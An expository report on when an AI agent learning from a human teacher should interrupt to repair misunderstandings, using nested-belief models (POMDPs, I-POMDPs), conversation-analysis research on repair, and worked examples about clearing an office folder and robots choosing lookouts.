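# When an AI agent should interrupt its human teacher to repair a misunderstanding

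## How a teacher's and an agent's beliefs come apart

An AI agent can learn a task from a person, the *teacher*, who tells it what to do or shows it how. The agent cannot directly observe the teacher's *intent*, which is what she wants done, so it has to infer it from her words, gestures, examples and reactions, and it can infer wrongly. The teacher also cannot see how the agent has understood her words, so she may repeat what it has already learned, move on while it is still uncertain, or misunderstand a question it asks her.

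A *repair* is an attempt by either party to remove a misunderstanding. An *interruption* is any act by which the agent takes the teacher's attention or turn unasked. Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues, in *Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning*, report that listeners in natural conversation prompt a repair about once every 80 seconds, and that the prompt and repair together tend to take no longer than the utterance that caused the trouble. An agent that learns from people has to decide when to do the same. Interrupting takes some of the teacher's attention and may disrupt a lesson that was going well, so the agent needs some estimate of what the teacher believes, including about the agent itself.

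### An instruction to "clear" a folder

Suppose an office worker is teaching a software agent her month-end routine: export the ledger, send a summary to the finance team, and clear the shared folder. "Clear" could mean archive the files or delete them. The agent replies "OK", and the teacher goes on to explain how she names the new month's folder.

A *belief*, in the technical sense that matters here, is a probability distribution over the things someone is unsure of. When the word applies to an agent, it stands for numbers that the agent stores and revises, with no claim about an inner life. In the office, the agent has beliefs at three levels:

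- *What it believes about the task.* It is almost certain that the folder holds last month's invoices and that deletion is permanent.
- *What it believes the teacher intends.* It puts 60% on archiving and 40% on deleting.
- *What it believes the teacher thinks it has understood.* She heard an "OK" and moved on, so it puts 90% on her thinking that it knows what "clear" meant.

A *nested belief* is a belief about someone else's belief. The agent's estimate of what the teacher thinks it has understood is nested twice, because it is a belief about her belief about the agent's belief.

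The agent is close to undecided about the teacher's intent, but it thinks she believes it is sure. This mismatch between levels is an *inconsistency* in the agent's nested beliefs. It is not a logical contradiction, since both beliefs can be accurate. It matters because a teacher who thinks the matter is settled has no reason to supply the missing word. If the agent deletes the invoices when she wanted them archived, she won't find out until she next needs one.

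The "OK" caused much of the problem. Thomaz and colleagues describe the same problem in robots that have to work out which object a person is referring to. The robot often guesses wrong, and if it then replies only "got it", the person may conclude that the two agree when they do not. Thomaz and colleagues judge this reply worse for shared understanding than admitting "I don't get it".

Misunderstandings of this sort can happen even when the teacher is careful. Chai, Cakmak and Sidner, in *Teaching Robots New Tasks through Natural Interaction*, point out that speakers leave unsaid whatever they assume their listeners know, and that a robot may lack much of that knowledge. In their example, an owner asks a household robot to grind an onion. The robot doesn't know the verb, so it asks, and the owner tells it to halve the onion, put it in the blender and press the top button. This case is easy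 because the robot can tell that it doesn't know the word, whereas the office agent knows two meanings of "clear" and could carry out either one without difficulty.

People often fail to allow for differences between their own view and a listener's, even when they can plainly see them. Thomaz and colleagues recount experiments in which a speaker saw three cups and the listener saw only the small and middle-sized ones. Speakers often asked for "the middle cup", though it was the bigger of the two cups the listener could see. Time pressure made the effect stronger. A person's view of a room differs much more from a robot's than from another person's, because the robot relies on cameras and software.

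### Choosing when the true state is hidden

To decide what to do about the folder, the agent needs a way to revise its beliefs and a way to turn them into a choice. The standard model for both is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the model from operations research into artificial intelligence. It has these parts:

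- a set of *states* the world might be in, one of which is the true one, hidden from the agent (here, whether the teacher wants the files archived or deleted);
- a set of *actions* (archive, delete, ask, wait);
- a *transition function* $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- a set of *observations*, with a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
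- a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each state.

The agent never learns the state for certain. It carries a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability, and after every action and observation it computes a new belief $b'$ by *Bayes' rule*:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability of landing in $s'$ before the agent accounts for the new observation. The factor $O$ scales that probability up or down according to how well $s'$ fits what the agent observed. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

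In the office the sum drops out, because the teacher's intent stays the same while the agent waits and watches. Suppose the agent sees her check the free space on the archive drive. A teacher who wanted the files archived might do that 60% of the time, and one who wanted them deleted 20% of the time. (The figures are invented for the example.)

| Teacher's intent | Belief before | Chance that she checks the drive | Product | Belief after |
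|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Delete | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Each number in the last column is the product divided by 0.44, the sum of the products. One glance at a drive raised the agent's belief from 60% to 82%, even though the teacher did not mean to tell it anything.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) uses a small game from Kaelbling and colleagues that makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. The player gains 10 by opening the door with the prize and loses 100 by opening the door with the tiger. The player can also listen for a growl, which loses 1 point,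 and hears it from the correct side 85% of the time.

At first, each door has a 50% chance of hiding the tiger, and opening one has an expected utility of −45. After one growl from the left, the player's belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected utility of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to about 0.97 and the expected utility of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. So a player who is 85% sure should wait to open a door, because the penalty for finding the tiger is ten times the reward for avoiding it. An agent that is 82% sure about a folder of invoices may be in a similar position.

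Listening is an action like any other in this model. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do some of each. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot's arrival, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The agent therefore compares asking the teacher what "clear" means with archiving, deleting and waiting on a single scale.

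### Beliefs about someone who also has beliefs

A POMDP can represent the teacher's intent as a hidden variable. It is less well suited to representing a teacher who watches the agent, revises her beliefs about it and acts on them. An ordinary POMDP treats other people's actions as noise with fixed probabilities in the transition function, and the agent cannot revise those probabilities no matter how long it interacts with those people.

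To deal with this, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, in a 2005 journal paper. They expanded the hidden state to include a model of the other agent as well as the state of the physical world. That model can include the other agent's preferences, beliefs and way of choosing actions. Updating becomes harder because the agent has to predict what the other agent did, which depends on what the other agent believed. It also has to work out what the other agent probably observed and how those observations changed the other agent's beliefs.

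The tiger game shows how this goes. Two players now listen at the same doors, each with hearing that is 85% accurate, and neither hears what the other hears. The first player knows that the second began with no idea where the tiger was. The first hears a growl from the left and moves to 0.85 for the left-hand door. What should it think the second player believes? If the tiger really is on the left, the second player heard it there with probability 0.85. If the tiger is on the right, the second player heard it on the left by mistake with probability 0.15. The chance that the second player also leans left is

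$$0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.745$$

which leaves about one chance in four that the two players now favour opposite doors. They started from the same belief, have equally good hearing and listened to the same tiger. Nobody made an error of reasoning.

Keeping track of the other player's beliefs helps, at least in the tiger game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let the players plan three steps ahead. With two steps left, the first player could predict with probability 0.966 that the second would listen again. If the first player treated the second as noise, its prediction stayed at 0.8 and its expected utility was lower. The game is very small, though, and the first player knows everything about the second except its beliefs about the tiger.

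The framework assumes that agents can neither observe one another's beliefs nor change them directly. If the office agent wants the teacher to stop thinking that it has understood, it has to do something she can perceive, such as speaking, pointing, or starting on the task where she can see it. A repair, then, is an action the agent chooses for its effect on what the teacher will observe and then conclude.

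A complete model of the teacher includes her model of the agent, which includes its model of her, and so on without end, so the nesting has to stop at some level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that infinitely nested beliefs correspond to ways of acting that no program can compute, and they compare this obstacle to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish (the halting problem). They therefore build the hierarchy from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the world and treats everyone else as noise, so its decision problem is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other party. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

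Modeling the misunderstanding about the folder requires level 2, because the agent's model of the teacher must include her belief about what the agent understood. The tiger game above stops at level 1. Whatever level the designer chooses, the agent can fail to predict someone who reasons more deeply than its model allows.

### The proposal to model the teacher

The idea of using this to learn from people comes from *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012), which models the human teacher as an agent with her own beliefs. The learner treats what it has to learn, such as the steps of a workflow or the conditions that trigger them, as hidden variables. It treats everything the teacher does, including speech, gesture, gaze and reward, as observations. At each step, the learner updates its beliefs about the task, about the teacher's beliefs about the task, and about how the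 teacher interpreted the learner's last action. It then searches through what both might do next and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Woodward and Wood expected interruptions to follow from this without anyone programming them in. A learner that found an inconsistency in its nested beliefs would speak up whenever it expected resolving it to help more than any other action. They named three kinds of exchange: the learner could report what it was unsure of, check what the teacher meant, or correct something the teacher had misread.

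They expected the same calculation to produce quieter behaviour too. A robot might raise its eyebrows to look uncertain and prompt the teacher to explain further. It might glance at her now and then so that she would not stop the lesson to check whether it was paying attention. They also wrote that "often not acting will be the optimal action", since a teacher in mid-explanation may be about to supply what the learner lacks. In the office, the teacher's next sentence could be "and then check that they've all arrived in the archive", and an agent that had interrupted would have distracted her with a question she was about to answer.

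The proposal rests on several assumptions, which Woodward and Wood mostly state openly:

- The teacher is present and is deliberately instructing the agent. Someone who merely goes about her work while the agent watches is not the main case.
- The teacher is rational in how she teaches. They concede that learning would be much harder if she taught step one, then step five, then step two.
- The utility function favours fast learning. An agent that placed no value on the teacher's time would have little reason to stop her from repeating herself.
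- The designer can supply the probabilities, for instance how often a teacher misspeaks. They suggested measuring these in experiments where one person teaches another.

The assumption that the teacher is rational looks the weakest. Woodward and Wood cite psychological research showing that people often do not choose by expected utility. They use it to explain why their learner is a poor model of human learning, but it applies equally to the teacher. An office worker may mention the folder halfway through explaining the ledger only because she has just remembered it. An agent that assumes she is a rational instructor may read meaning into the order of her sentences and become confident in a mistaken view of what she thinks it knows.

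Woodward and Wood offered no experiment to support the proposal. They left open how deep the nesting should go, what the model at the bottom should be and what the agent should maximize. Their separate robot experiment, reported in *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), used the simpler model. As evidence that nested models produce such exchanges, they cited work on cooperating software agents from 2001, which predates the I-POMDP by some years.

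Later work by Woodward gives the prediction some indirect support. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of simulated agents on a shared reward for collecting the right objects in a grid. One agent, the principal, knew which kind of object to collect, and the other, the assistant, usually had to find out. In one experiment, the researchers showed the assistant the answer in half of the tasks, so the principal could not tell whether it needed help. They also applied a small penalty each time the principal moved. The assistant learned to ask for help by stepping into the principal's field of view when it did not know whether to collect an object. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

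The question emerged without anyone programming it, as the 2012 proposal predicted. But these agents were neural networks with no explicit beliefs about each other's beliefs, so the result shows that a shared reward can be enough to produce asking, not that nested modelling produces it. The experiment was also very small. It used the same eight possible tasks for training and testing, and another network, rather than a human, answered the question.

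In a different experiment, Woodward and colleagues had ten people play the principal in a fruit-collecting game. They scored 4.2 on average with the assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of the games, the assistant settled on the wrong fruit and collected nothing else. When it settled on the right fruit, the pairs did as well as two agents that had trained together.

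## Three kinds of repair, and the argument for interrupting

Woodward and Wood described each of their three exchanges in a single sentence, and called them "interruption", "clarification" and "correction". All three interrupt the teacher, so this report uses narrower names for them, the *uncertainty report*, the *confirmation question* and the *agent's correction*. Each starts from a different mismatch in the agent's nested beliefs and requires something different from the teacher.

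### The uncertainty report

Woodward and Wood describe an agent that interrupts its teacher to say that it understands what she is teaching but is less certain about something else. In an uncertainty report, the agent therefore tells the teacher both what it has understood and what it is still unsure of.

Suppose the office worker goes back over the ledger export, which the agent already knows how to do. The agent is 97% sure of the steps, but 80% sure she thinks it still needs help with them. The mismatch is reversed for the folder, where the agent is unsure what she wants but thinks she believes it knows. So it says, "I'm clear on the export. I'm not sure what you want me to do with the files when I clear the folder." She should then stop explaining the export and explain what to do with the files.

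The agent needs to tell her both that it knows the export and that it is unsure about the folder. If it mentioned only the export, she might move on to something else it knew, and if it mentioned only the folder, she might answer and then return to the ledger.

### The confirmation question

Here the agent tells the teacher that something she did or said "came through as x" and asks whether she intended y. What her signal seemed to mean conflicts with what the agent, taking everything else into account, thinks she may have wanted. The agent also thinks she believes it understood her.

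In the office, the word "clear" might suggest deleting, while the teacher's glance at the free space on the archive drive suggests archiving. The agent says, "I took 'clear' to mean delete. Did you want me to archive the files?" If she did, she can say so and choose a better word next month. If she meant delete, she can answer in one word and continue the lesson.

A *clarifying question* is any question about what the teacher meant, including a confirmation question. "What do you mean by 'clear'?" is also a clarifying question, but it gives her no interpretation to accept or reject, so she has to do all the explaining.

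*Collaborating on Referring Expressions* (Heeman and Hirst, 1995) presents a computational model of how two parties settle which object a description refers to. One party offers a description, and the other accepts it, rejects it or postpones judgement. Either of them may then rephrase it, and they repeat this until both accept the result. The pattern comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), in which participants had to describe abstract figures to each other. When one speaker described a figure as a man reading with his book to the left, the listener replied, "Okay, kind of standing up?" and the speaker needed only to say "Yeah". Heeman and Hirst's model has no step for weighing whether another round is worthwhile, whereas Woodward and Wood's learner would weigh this every time.

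### The agent's correction

Woodward and Wood call their third exchange the inverse of the confirmation question. The agent asked about one thing but believes the teacher thinks it asked about another.

For example, the agent asks, "Should I keep the old ones?", meaning last month's invoices. The teacher has been looking at the ledger and replies, "Yes, finance still uses those column names." The agent says, "I was asking about the old invoices in the folder, not the columns." The teacher should then drop her first answer and answer the question the agent asked. If the agent had said nothing, it would still have no answer, and she would think she had given one.

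This definition covers only misread questions, but a teacher can misread an agent's actions just as easily. Suppose the agent has decided to archive the invoices and opens the delete menu only to find out whether a deletion can be undone. The teacher sees the menu, mistakenly concludes that the agent took her instruction to mean delete, and begins to explain why she needs the invoices. The agent can say, "I'm planning to archive them. I was only checking whether I could undo a deletion." Once she knows this, she can stop explaining.

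It makes sense to count this as an agent's correction too, because in both cases the teacher is wrong about something the agent is in a position to know, either what it asked or how it understood her instruction. The agent has no such authority over what she wants, so if it says "You don't really need these invoices", it is trying to change her mind, even if it has good reasons.

### Acts that look like repairs

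Several other things that an agent might say to a teacher sound similar and do a different job:

- *Asking for a new label or example.* "Does this receipt count as an invoice?" The teacher hasn't said anything about receipts, so there is nothing yet for the agent to have misunderstood.
- *Asking permission.* "May I delete these 212 files?" The agent may have understood her perfectly and lack only the authority to go ahead. The request can still expose a misreading, because a teacher who wanted an archive will object to the word "delete".
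- *Acknowledging receipt.* "OK" claims understanding without showing what the agent understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe such words as a listener's way of passing up the chance to start a repair.
- *Reporting an error.* "The archive drive is full." The teacher would need to know this even if she and the agent understood each other completely.

Some acts are harder to classify, and it helps to ask which belief the agent meant to change. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I delete the subfolders too?" This is a clarifying question rather than a confirmation question, because the agent takes deletion for granted and asks only about the subfolders. But the question also reveals that the agent interpreted "clear" as "delete." A teacher who wanted an archive will stop the agent there, in which case the teacher makes the repair.

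An agent might also word its question that way on purpose. Thomaz and colleagues distinguish *explicit confirmation*, where the agent asks outright whether it has understood, from *implicit confirmation*, where it shows its understanding through its next relevant action. Asking outright makes mistakes easier to correct but can make the exchange long and cumbersome. Implicit confirmation is quicker and more natural, but a mistake may stay hidden for longer. The teacher could not tell from the subfolder question alone whether the agent had meant to reveal its interpretation.

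The agent uses a different mixture when it says "I think you mean archive" and starts archiving without waiting for an answer. It is acting on its best guess while letting the teacher see that guess, and it will take her silence as agreement. This is reasonable for archiving, which she can reverse, but not for permanently deleting files, because her objection would come too late to save them.

An instruction can also be clear but probably mistaken. Suppose that in early May, while teaching the routine for April, the teacher says, "Delete the March folder." She may have misspoken, in which case the agent can ask a confirmation question, such as "I heard March. Did you mean April?" Or she may really want the March folder gone because she doesn't know that the auditors need it. In that case the agent has understood her, so telling her about the auditors is a warning rather than a repair, though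 it may be more valuable than any repair. When the agent can't tell which of these has happened, it can say, "The auditors still need the March folder. Is that the one you meant?"

### How people do it

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk, distinguish between who starts a repair and who completes it. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) found in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* that speakers correct themselves far more often than listeners correct them. A listener who notices a mistake usually just points to it. In one of their recordings, a man calls a waitress a waiter, and his friend only repeats the word as a question. The man supplies "waitress", and the friend replies "that's better", which suggests the friend already knew the right word.

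Listeners also rarely interrupt a faulty sentence, and they often leave a short gap after it, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. An agent has the same reason to hold a confirmation question until the teacher finishes her sentence. When the agent does ask, it starts the repair and the teacher completes it, which is how people prefer to divide the work between listener and speaker.

Uncertainty reports fit this pattern less well, because they may go back several minutes in a lesson. Schegloff and colleagues found that listeners started nearly all their repairs in the turn right after the trouble. *Repair*, a 2018 review, adds that later research found listeners also starting repairs in later turns. An agent that returns to something the teacher said five minutes ago should probably remind her what it was.

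People seldom correct each other, because someone who has understood a sentence well enough to correct it has also understood it well enough to reply. Schegloff and colleagues observed that people overwhelmingly just reply. When they do correct each other, they tend to sound unsure, as in "You mean narrow?". Replying is usually safe in conversation, because a reply based on a misunderstanding tends to sound wrong straight away. Carrying on is less safe for an agent, whose next move may be to delete a folder that nobody is looking at. The agent could be confidently mistaken, carry on as a person would, and give the teacher no sign that anything had gone wrong.

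Schegloff and colleagues mention one apparent exception: adults seem to correct children, and perhaps anyone who is still learning, more freely. They offer this cautiously, based on passing observation and a small amount of recorded data. The exception would allow the teacher to correct the agent bluntly, but not the other way around.

When a teacher has misread the agent's question and the agent tells her so, a learner is correcting its teacher, but it is also repairing how its own words were received, which people do routinely. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls this *third position repair* because the repair comes third, after the misunderstood remark and the reply that reveals the misunderstanding. During a hurricane emergency, for example, a press officer asked an engineer which ones were closed and which were open. He said "most of 'em" and began pointing. She told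 him she meant the roads, not the shelters, and he said "Oh!" and listed roads.

Schegloff found that these repairs draw on up to four parts, in a regular order:

1. a word such as "no" that announces the repair;
2. an acceptance of the reply, almost only where the other person had taken the remark as a complaint and responded with, say, an apology;
3. a rejection of the misreading ("I don't mean the shelters");
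4. the repair itself, most often introduced by "I mean".

Speakers are least likely to leave out the fourth part. There they may repeat the original remark more clearly, contrast it with the misreading, put it in other words, give specific examples or explain why they said it. To produce the rejection, a speaker usually has to work out what the other person took her to mean, which is the kind of nested belief the office agent needs. Schegloff found it striking that people can do this, given how committed they are to their own meaning, and noted that sometimes they can't.

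The press officer caught the mistake because the engineer pointed. If he had only said "most of them", she might have told reporters that most of the roads were closed. Schegloff calls this the last systematic opportunity to catch such a misunderstanding, and whether anyone can take it depends on how much the reply reveals about how the listener understood the question. A bare "yes" reveals almost nothing, so "Should I keep the old ones?" is a poor question for an agent to ask. "Should I archive the April invoices or delete them?" is better, because the teacher can hardly answer it while thinking about column names.

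The ways in which listeners start a repair vary little between languages. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, which is the source of the 80-second figure that Thomaz and colleagues give. Three types of signal made up about 92% of the cases:

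| Type of signal | Example | What the speaker typically does next | Average length of signal (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Repeats the remark | 3.7 |
| Request about one part | "Who?" | Repeats or clarifies that part | 10.4 |
| Offer of an interpretation | "She had a boy?" | Confirms it | 13.0 |

A confirmation question counts as an offer. "Who?" loosely resembles the uncertainty report, because it implies that the listener caught everything else.

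Listeners in all 12 languages tended to choose the most specific signal they could. "Huh?" takes the listener the least work and the speaker the most, but people used it mainly when there was noise, when two people had talked at once, or when the listener had been busy with something else. Its estimated probability was between 76% and 78% in those conditions and 39% in ordinary ones. An agent that can already name two readings of "clear" should likewise offer one of them instead of saying "Please clarify your request", which is as unspecific as "Huh?".

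We can't infer how often an agent should interrupt from how often people signal trouble. The recordings are of chats between friends and relatives, and the count includes words that people failed to hear. Many agents also communicate in writing, where repairs may go differently. *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a 2025 study, found that people on the forum often started repairs but often left them uncompleted.

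Clark and Brennan explain choices like these by *least collaborative effort*, which they take from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. On this view, two people try to minimize the total work they do from the start of a remark until they both accept it. It takes less work for speakers to repair their own mistakes, because a listener's repair takes extra turns and the speaker still has to agree with the result. The same principle explains why people say imperfect things. It may take less joint work to say "clear the folder" and answer one question than to compose an instruction that nobody could misread.

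How much work a speaker and listener need to put into understanding each other depends on what they are trying to do. Clark and Brennan propose that people stop once they both believe the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes". An instruction to delete a year's invoices needs to be understood more precisely than an anecdote, for which a vague grasp is usually enough.

Davies (2006) disputes the cooperative part of this account. She derived predictions from the competing principles and tested them by coding how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues. The results most strongly supported least *individual* effort over the collaborative principle. Dingemanse and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their own results as evidence that listeners take on extra work to spare the speaker. Both findings can be right, since Dingemanse and colleagues looked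 only at repairs that a listener had started. A designer would be wise to plan for the teacher that Davies's results suggest, who gives short instructions and short answers and leaves most of the work to the agent.

Counting the teacher's and the learner's efforts equally makes sense when both are people. But an agent can easily compare ten readings of an instruction, while each question it asks takes the teacher's attention, so it is fair to give her effort much more weight than the agent's.

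### The argument in five premises

Human custom suggests how to word a repair and when to say it. It is less help with whether a particular misunderstanding is worth raising at all, particularly when one party can delete files out of the other's sight. The case for interrupting rests on five premises:

1. The agent can detect the mismatch between its beliefs and what the teacher thinks, means or has understood.
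2. The teacher's response will settle it.
3. Settling it will improve what the agent does or what the teacher teaches next.
4. The improvement is worth more than the interruption costs, and interrupting does better than any cheaper option.
5. The agent can estimate these quantities well enough to act on them.

The conclusion is that the agent should interrupt to repair a misunderstanding when, and only when, all five hold.

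Taken as yes-or-no conditions, the first two would be too strict. An agent is rarely certain that a misunderstanding exists or that the teacher's answer will end it, and a small chance of deleting the wrong files can justify a question. It is better to treat them as probabilities, which multiply the benefit that the fourth premise weighs against the cost:

$$\Pr(\text{mismatch}) \times \Pr(\text{answer settles it}) \times \text{benefit} > \text{cost}$$

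If there is a 20% chance of a mismatch and a 50% chance that the answer would settle it, a question with a 1-point penalty is worth asking when the repair would gain more than 10 points. Even then, an option with a smaller penalty may be better.

The first premise fails completely when the second reading never occurs to the agent. If it has only seen "clear" used to mean "delete", it has no doubt to report and no alternative to offer, so it deletes the invoices. The second premise fails if the teacher replies "just do the usual", or if she hasn't decided what she wants.

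The third premise rules out questions that make the agent more certain and change nothing else. Designers often reward certainty directly. In their early robot experiments, Woodward and Wood set the utility to the negative of *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a belief is, so the robot chose whatever would make it most certain about what it was learning. An agent with that goal would want to know why the folder has a blue icon, even if the answer changed nothing it did. The premise also mentions what the teacher teaches next because an agent that says "I'm clear on the export" learns nothing by saying it, but saves her from having to explain the export.

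The less disruptive options in the fourth premise include waiting for the teacher's next sentence, looking the answer up, and archiving the files now, since that is easy to undo. Some signals are also less disruptive than speech. Woodward and Wood describe a robot that points at an object to direct the teacher's attention. If it points too briefly, it can't be sure that she looked, and if it points for too long, it holds up the lesson. They expected the utility calculation to find the best duration.

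The fifth premise is that the agent can tell when an interruption is worth making. Woodward and Wood's own method makes this premise hard to meet, because the computation grows exponentially with the depth of the nested beliefs, the number of steps the agent looks ahead and the complexity of what it must represent. They thought sampling some of the possibilities would help but expected computation to "remain a major problem".

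A designer can avoid part of the difficulty by making the estimate in advance and giving the agent a fixed rule, such as "always confirm before a permanent deletion". The agent then needs no model of the teacher's beliefs to ask at the right moment. But it will also ask when she has just explicitly said that she wants the files permanently deleted.

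## What a message to the teacher is worth

To judge whether interrupting the teacher is worth the disruption, the agent needs to put a number on the benefit. In *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001) define such a number for any message one agent might send another. Woodward and Wood cited this work on software agents as evidence for their own proposal.

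The speaker does the calculation before it says anything. It predicts what the hearer will do if it stays silent, and finds its own best action $X$. Then it predicts what the hearer would do after receiving message $M$, and finds its best action $Y$ in that case, which may be the same one. The utility of the message is the difference between the two expected utilities:

$$U(M) = U_{p^M}(Y) - U_p(X)$$

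Here $p$ is the speaker's prediction of the hearer's behaviour without the message, and $p^M$ is its prediction with the message. The speaker sends the message with the highest utility, or stays silent if no message has utility above zero.

A message can be informative and still be worth nothing. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee imagine two agents assembling a bicycle from parts scattered around a garage. If one tells the other where the front wheel is, they finish sooner. If it instead says how hot Alpha Centauri is, the other learns something, but neither acts differently, so the message has zero utility. A message in a language the hearer doesn't understand also has zero utility.

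This utility is what a message is worth to its sender, whereas the *value of information* is what information is worth to its receiver. The two are equal when both parties want exactly the same thing or when the sender is asking a question. Otherwise they can differ, so a designer who wants the agent to consider a message's benefit to the teacher has to include that benefit in the agent's utility function.

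### Two robots and two lookouts

In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's main example, two robots gather information from lookout points. An observation from the low lookout is worth 2, and one from the high lookout is worth 4. A second observation from the same place adds nothing. Each robot's payoff is the total worth of both robots' observations, minus a deduction for its own travel. Robot 1's deduction is 1 for the low lookout and 2 for the high one. Robot 2's is 2 for the low lookout and 1 for the high one.

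Robot 1's payoffs are therefore:

| Robot 1's choice | Robot 2 goes low | Robot 2 goes high | Robot 2 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go low | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go high | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Robot 1 gets its best outcome, 5, when each robot goes to the lookout nearer to it. But trees stand between robot 2 and the high lookout, and robot 1 thinks there is a 0.9 chance that robot 2 can't see that lookout.

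To choose well, robot 1 has to predict robot 2, whose payoffs are these if it can see both lookouts:

| Robot 2's choice | Robot 1 goes low | Robot 1 goes high | Robot 1 stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go low | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Go high | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In this version, robot 2 knows nothing about robot 1's plans, so it treats them as equally likely. If it can see the high lookout, going high averages 3.67 and its other two options average 1.33 and 2, so it goes high. If it can't see the high lookout, its table has no middle row or middle column. Going low then averages 0 and staying put averages 1, so it stays put.

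Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to go high with probability 0.1 and to stay put with probability 0.9. Its own options have these expected utilities:

- going low: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4
- going high: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2
- staying put: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4

It goes high and expects 2, although it has further to travel than robot 2, which will probably be sitting idle.

Suppose robot 1 first tells robot 2 that there is a high lookout behind the trees. Robot 2 is then certain to go there. Robot 1 goes low, and its expected payoff rises from 2 to 5, so the message is worth 3.

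If robot 2 understands the message with probability $p$, it goes high with probability 0.1 + 0.9$p$. Going low is then worth 1.4 + 3.6$p$ to robot 1, while going high is still worth 2. When $p$ is above 1/6, the message is therefore worth 3.6$p$ − 0.6, or 1.2 if robot 2 understands it half the time. When $p$ is below 1/6, the message is worth nothing, because robot 1 will go high anyway and get 2 whether or not robot 2 turns up.

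Robot 1 could instead announce, "I will observe from the high lookout." Robot 2 would then have no reason to go there, and going low and staying put would be equally good for it, whether or not it can see through the trees. Robot 1 treats that choice as a coin toss. It would then earn 4 or 2 by going high, an average of 3, so the announcement is worth 1, or $p$ if it gets through with probability $p$. Comparing the two formulas shows that the announcement is the better message when $p$ is below about 0.23, because robot 1 can follow the same plan whether or not it is heard.

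A person who heard the announcement would also learn that a high lookout exists. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee set this aside to keep the two kinds of message separate, but the overlap is useful to an agent with a teacher. When the office agent says "I'm going to archive the files now", the teacher learns both what it will do and how it understood "clear".

### Acknowledging a message

Among these examples, the acknowledgement comes closest to repairing a belief about a belief. Suppose robot 2 can see the high lookout and says so over an unreliable channel. The message arrives, so robot 1 knows what robot 2 can see, but robot 2 doesn't know that robot 1 knows until it receives an acknowledgement.

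In this version robot 2 understands robot 1's situation and can repeat the arithmetic above. What it does depends on how likely it thinks it is that its message arrived:

- *Above 1/6.* It predicts that robot 1 will go low, so it goes high. Robot 1 can rely on this, go low and collect 5. An acknowledgement would change nothing, and is worth 0.
- *Below 1/6.* It predicts that robot 1 will go high, so it goes low or stays put, with equal probability. The best robot 1 can do is to go high, for an average of 3. An acknowledgement that is sure to arrive would bring back the payoff of 5, and is worth 2.

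How much the robots' beliefs differ is therefore a poor guide to whether robot 1 should speak. Even if robot 2 were 80% sure that its message never arrived, and robot 1 were certain that it did, an acknowledgement would be worth nothing, because robot 2 will go to the high lookout anyway. Similarly, if a teacher doubts that the agent has understood the ledger export but is about to move on regardless, a message confirming that it has understood would be worth nothing.

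Now suppose that robot 2 is in the doubtful state, below 1/6, and that the acknowledgement itself gets through only with probability $p$. If it does, robot 2 goes high. If it doesn't, robot 2 goes low or stays put as before. So robot 2 goes low with probability (1 − $p$)/2, goes high with probability $p$ and stays put with probability (1 − $p$)/2. Multiplying by robot 1's payoffs gives:

$$
\begin{aligned}
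\text{go low:}\quad & 1\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} + 5p + 1\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} = 1 + 4p\\
\text{go high:}\quad & 4\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} + 2p + 2\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} = 3 - p\\
\text{stay put:}\quad & 2\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} + 4p + 0\cdot\tfrac{1-p}{2} = 1 + 3p
\end{aligned}
$$

Without an acknowledgement robot 1 expects 3, so the value of sending one is the best of these three figures minus 3:

| Chance that the acknowledgement gets through | Go low | Go high | Stay put | Value of acknowledging |
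|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 |

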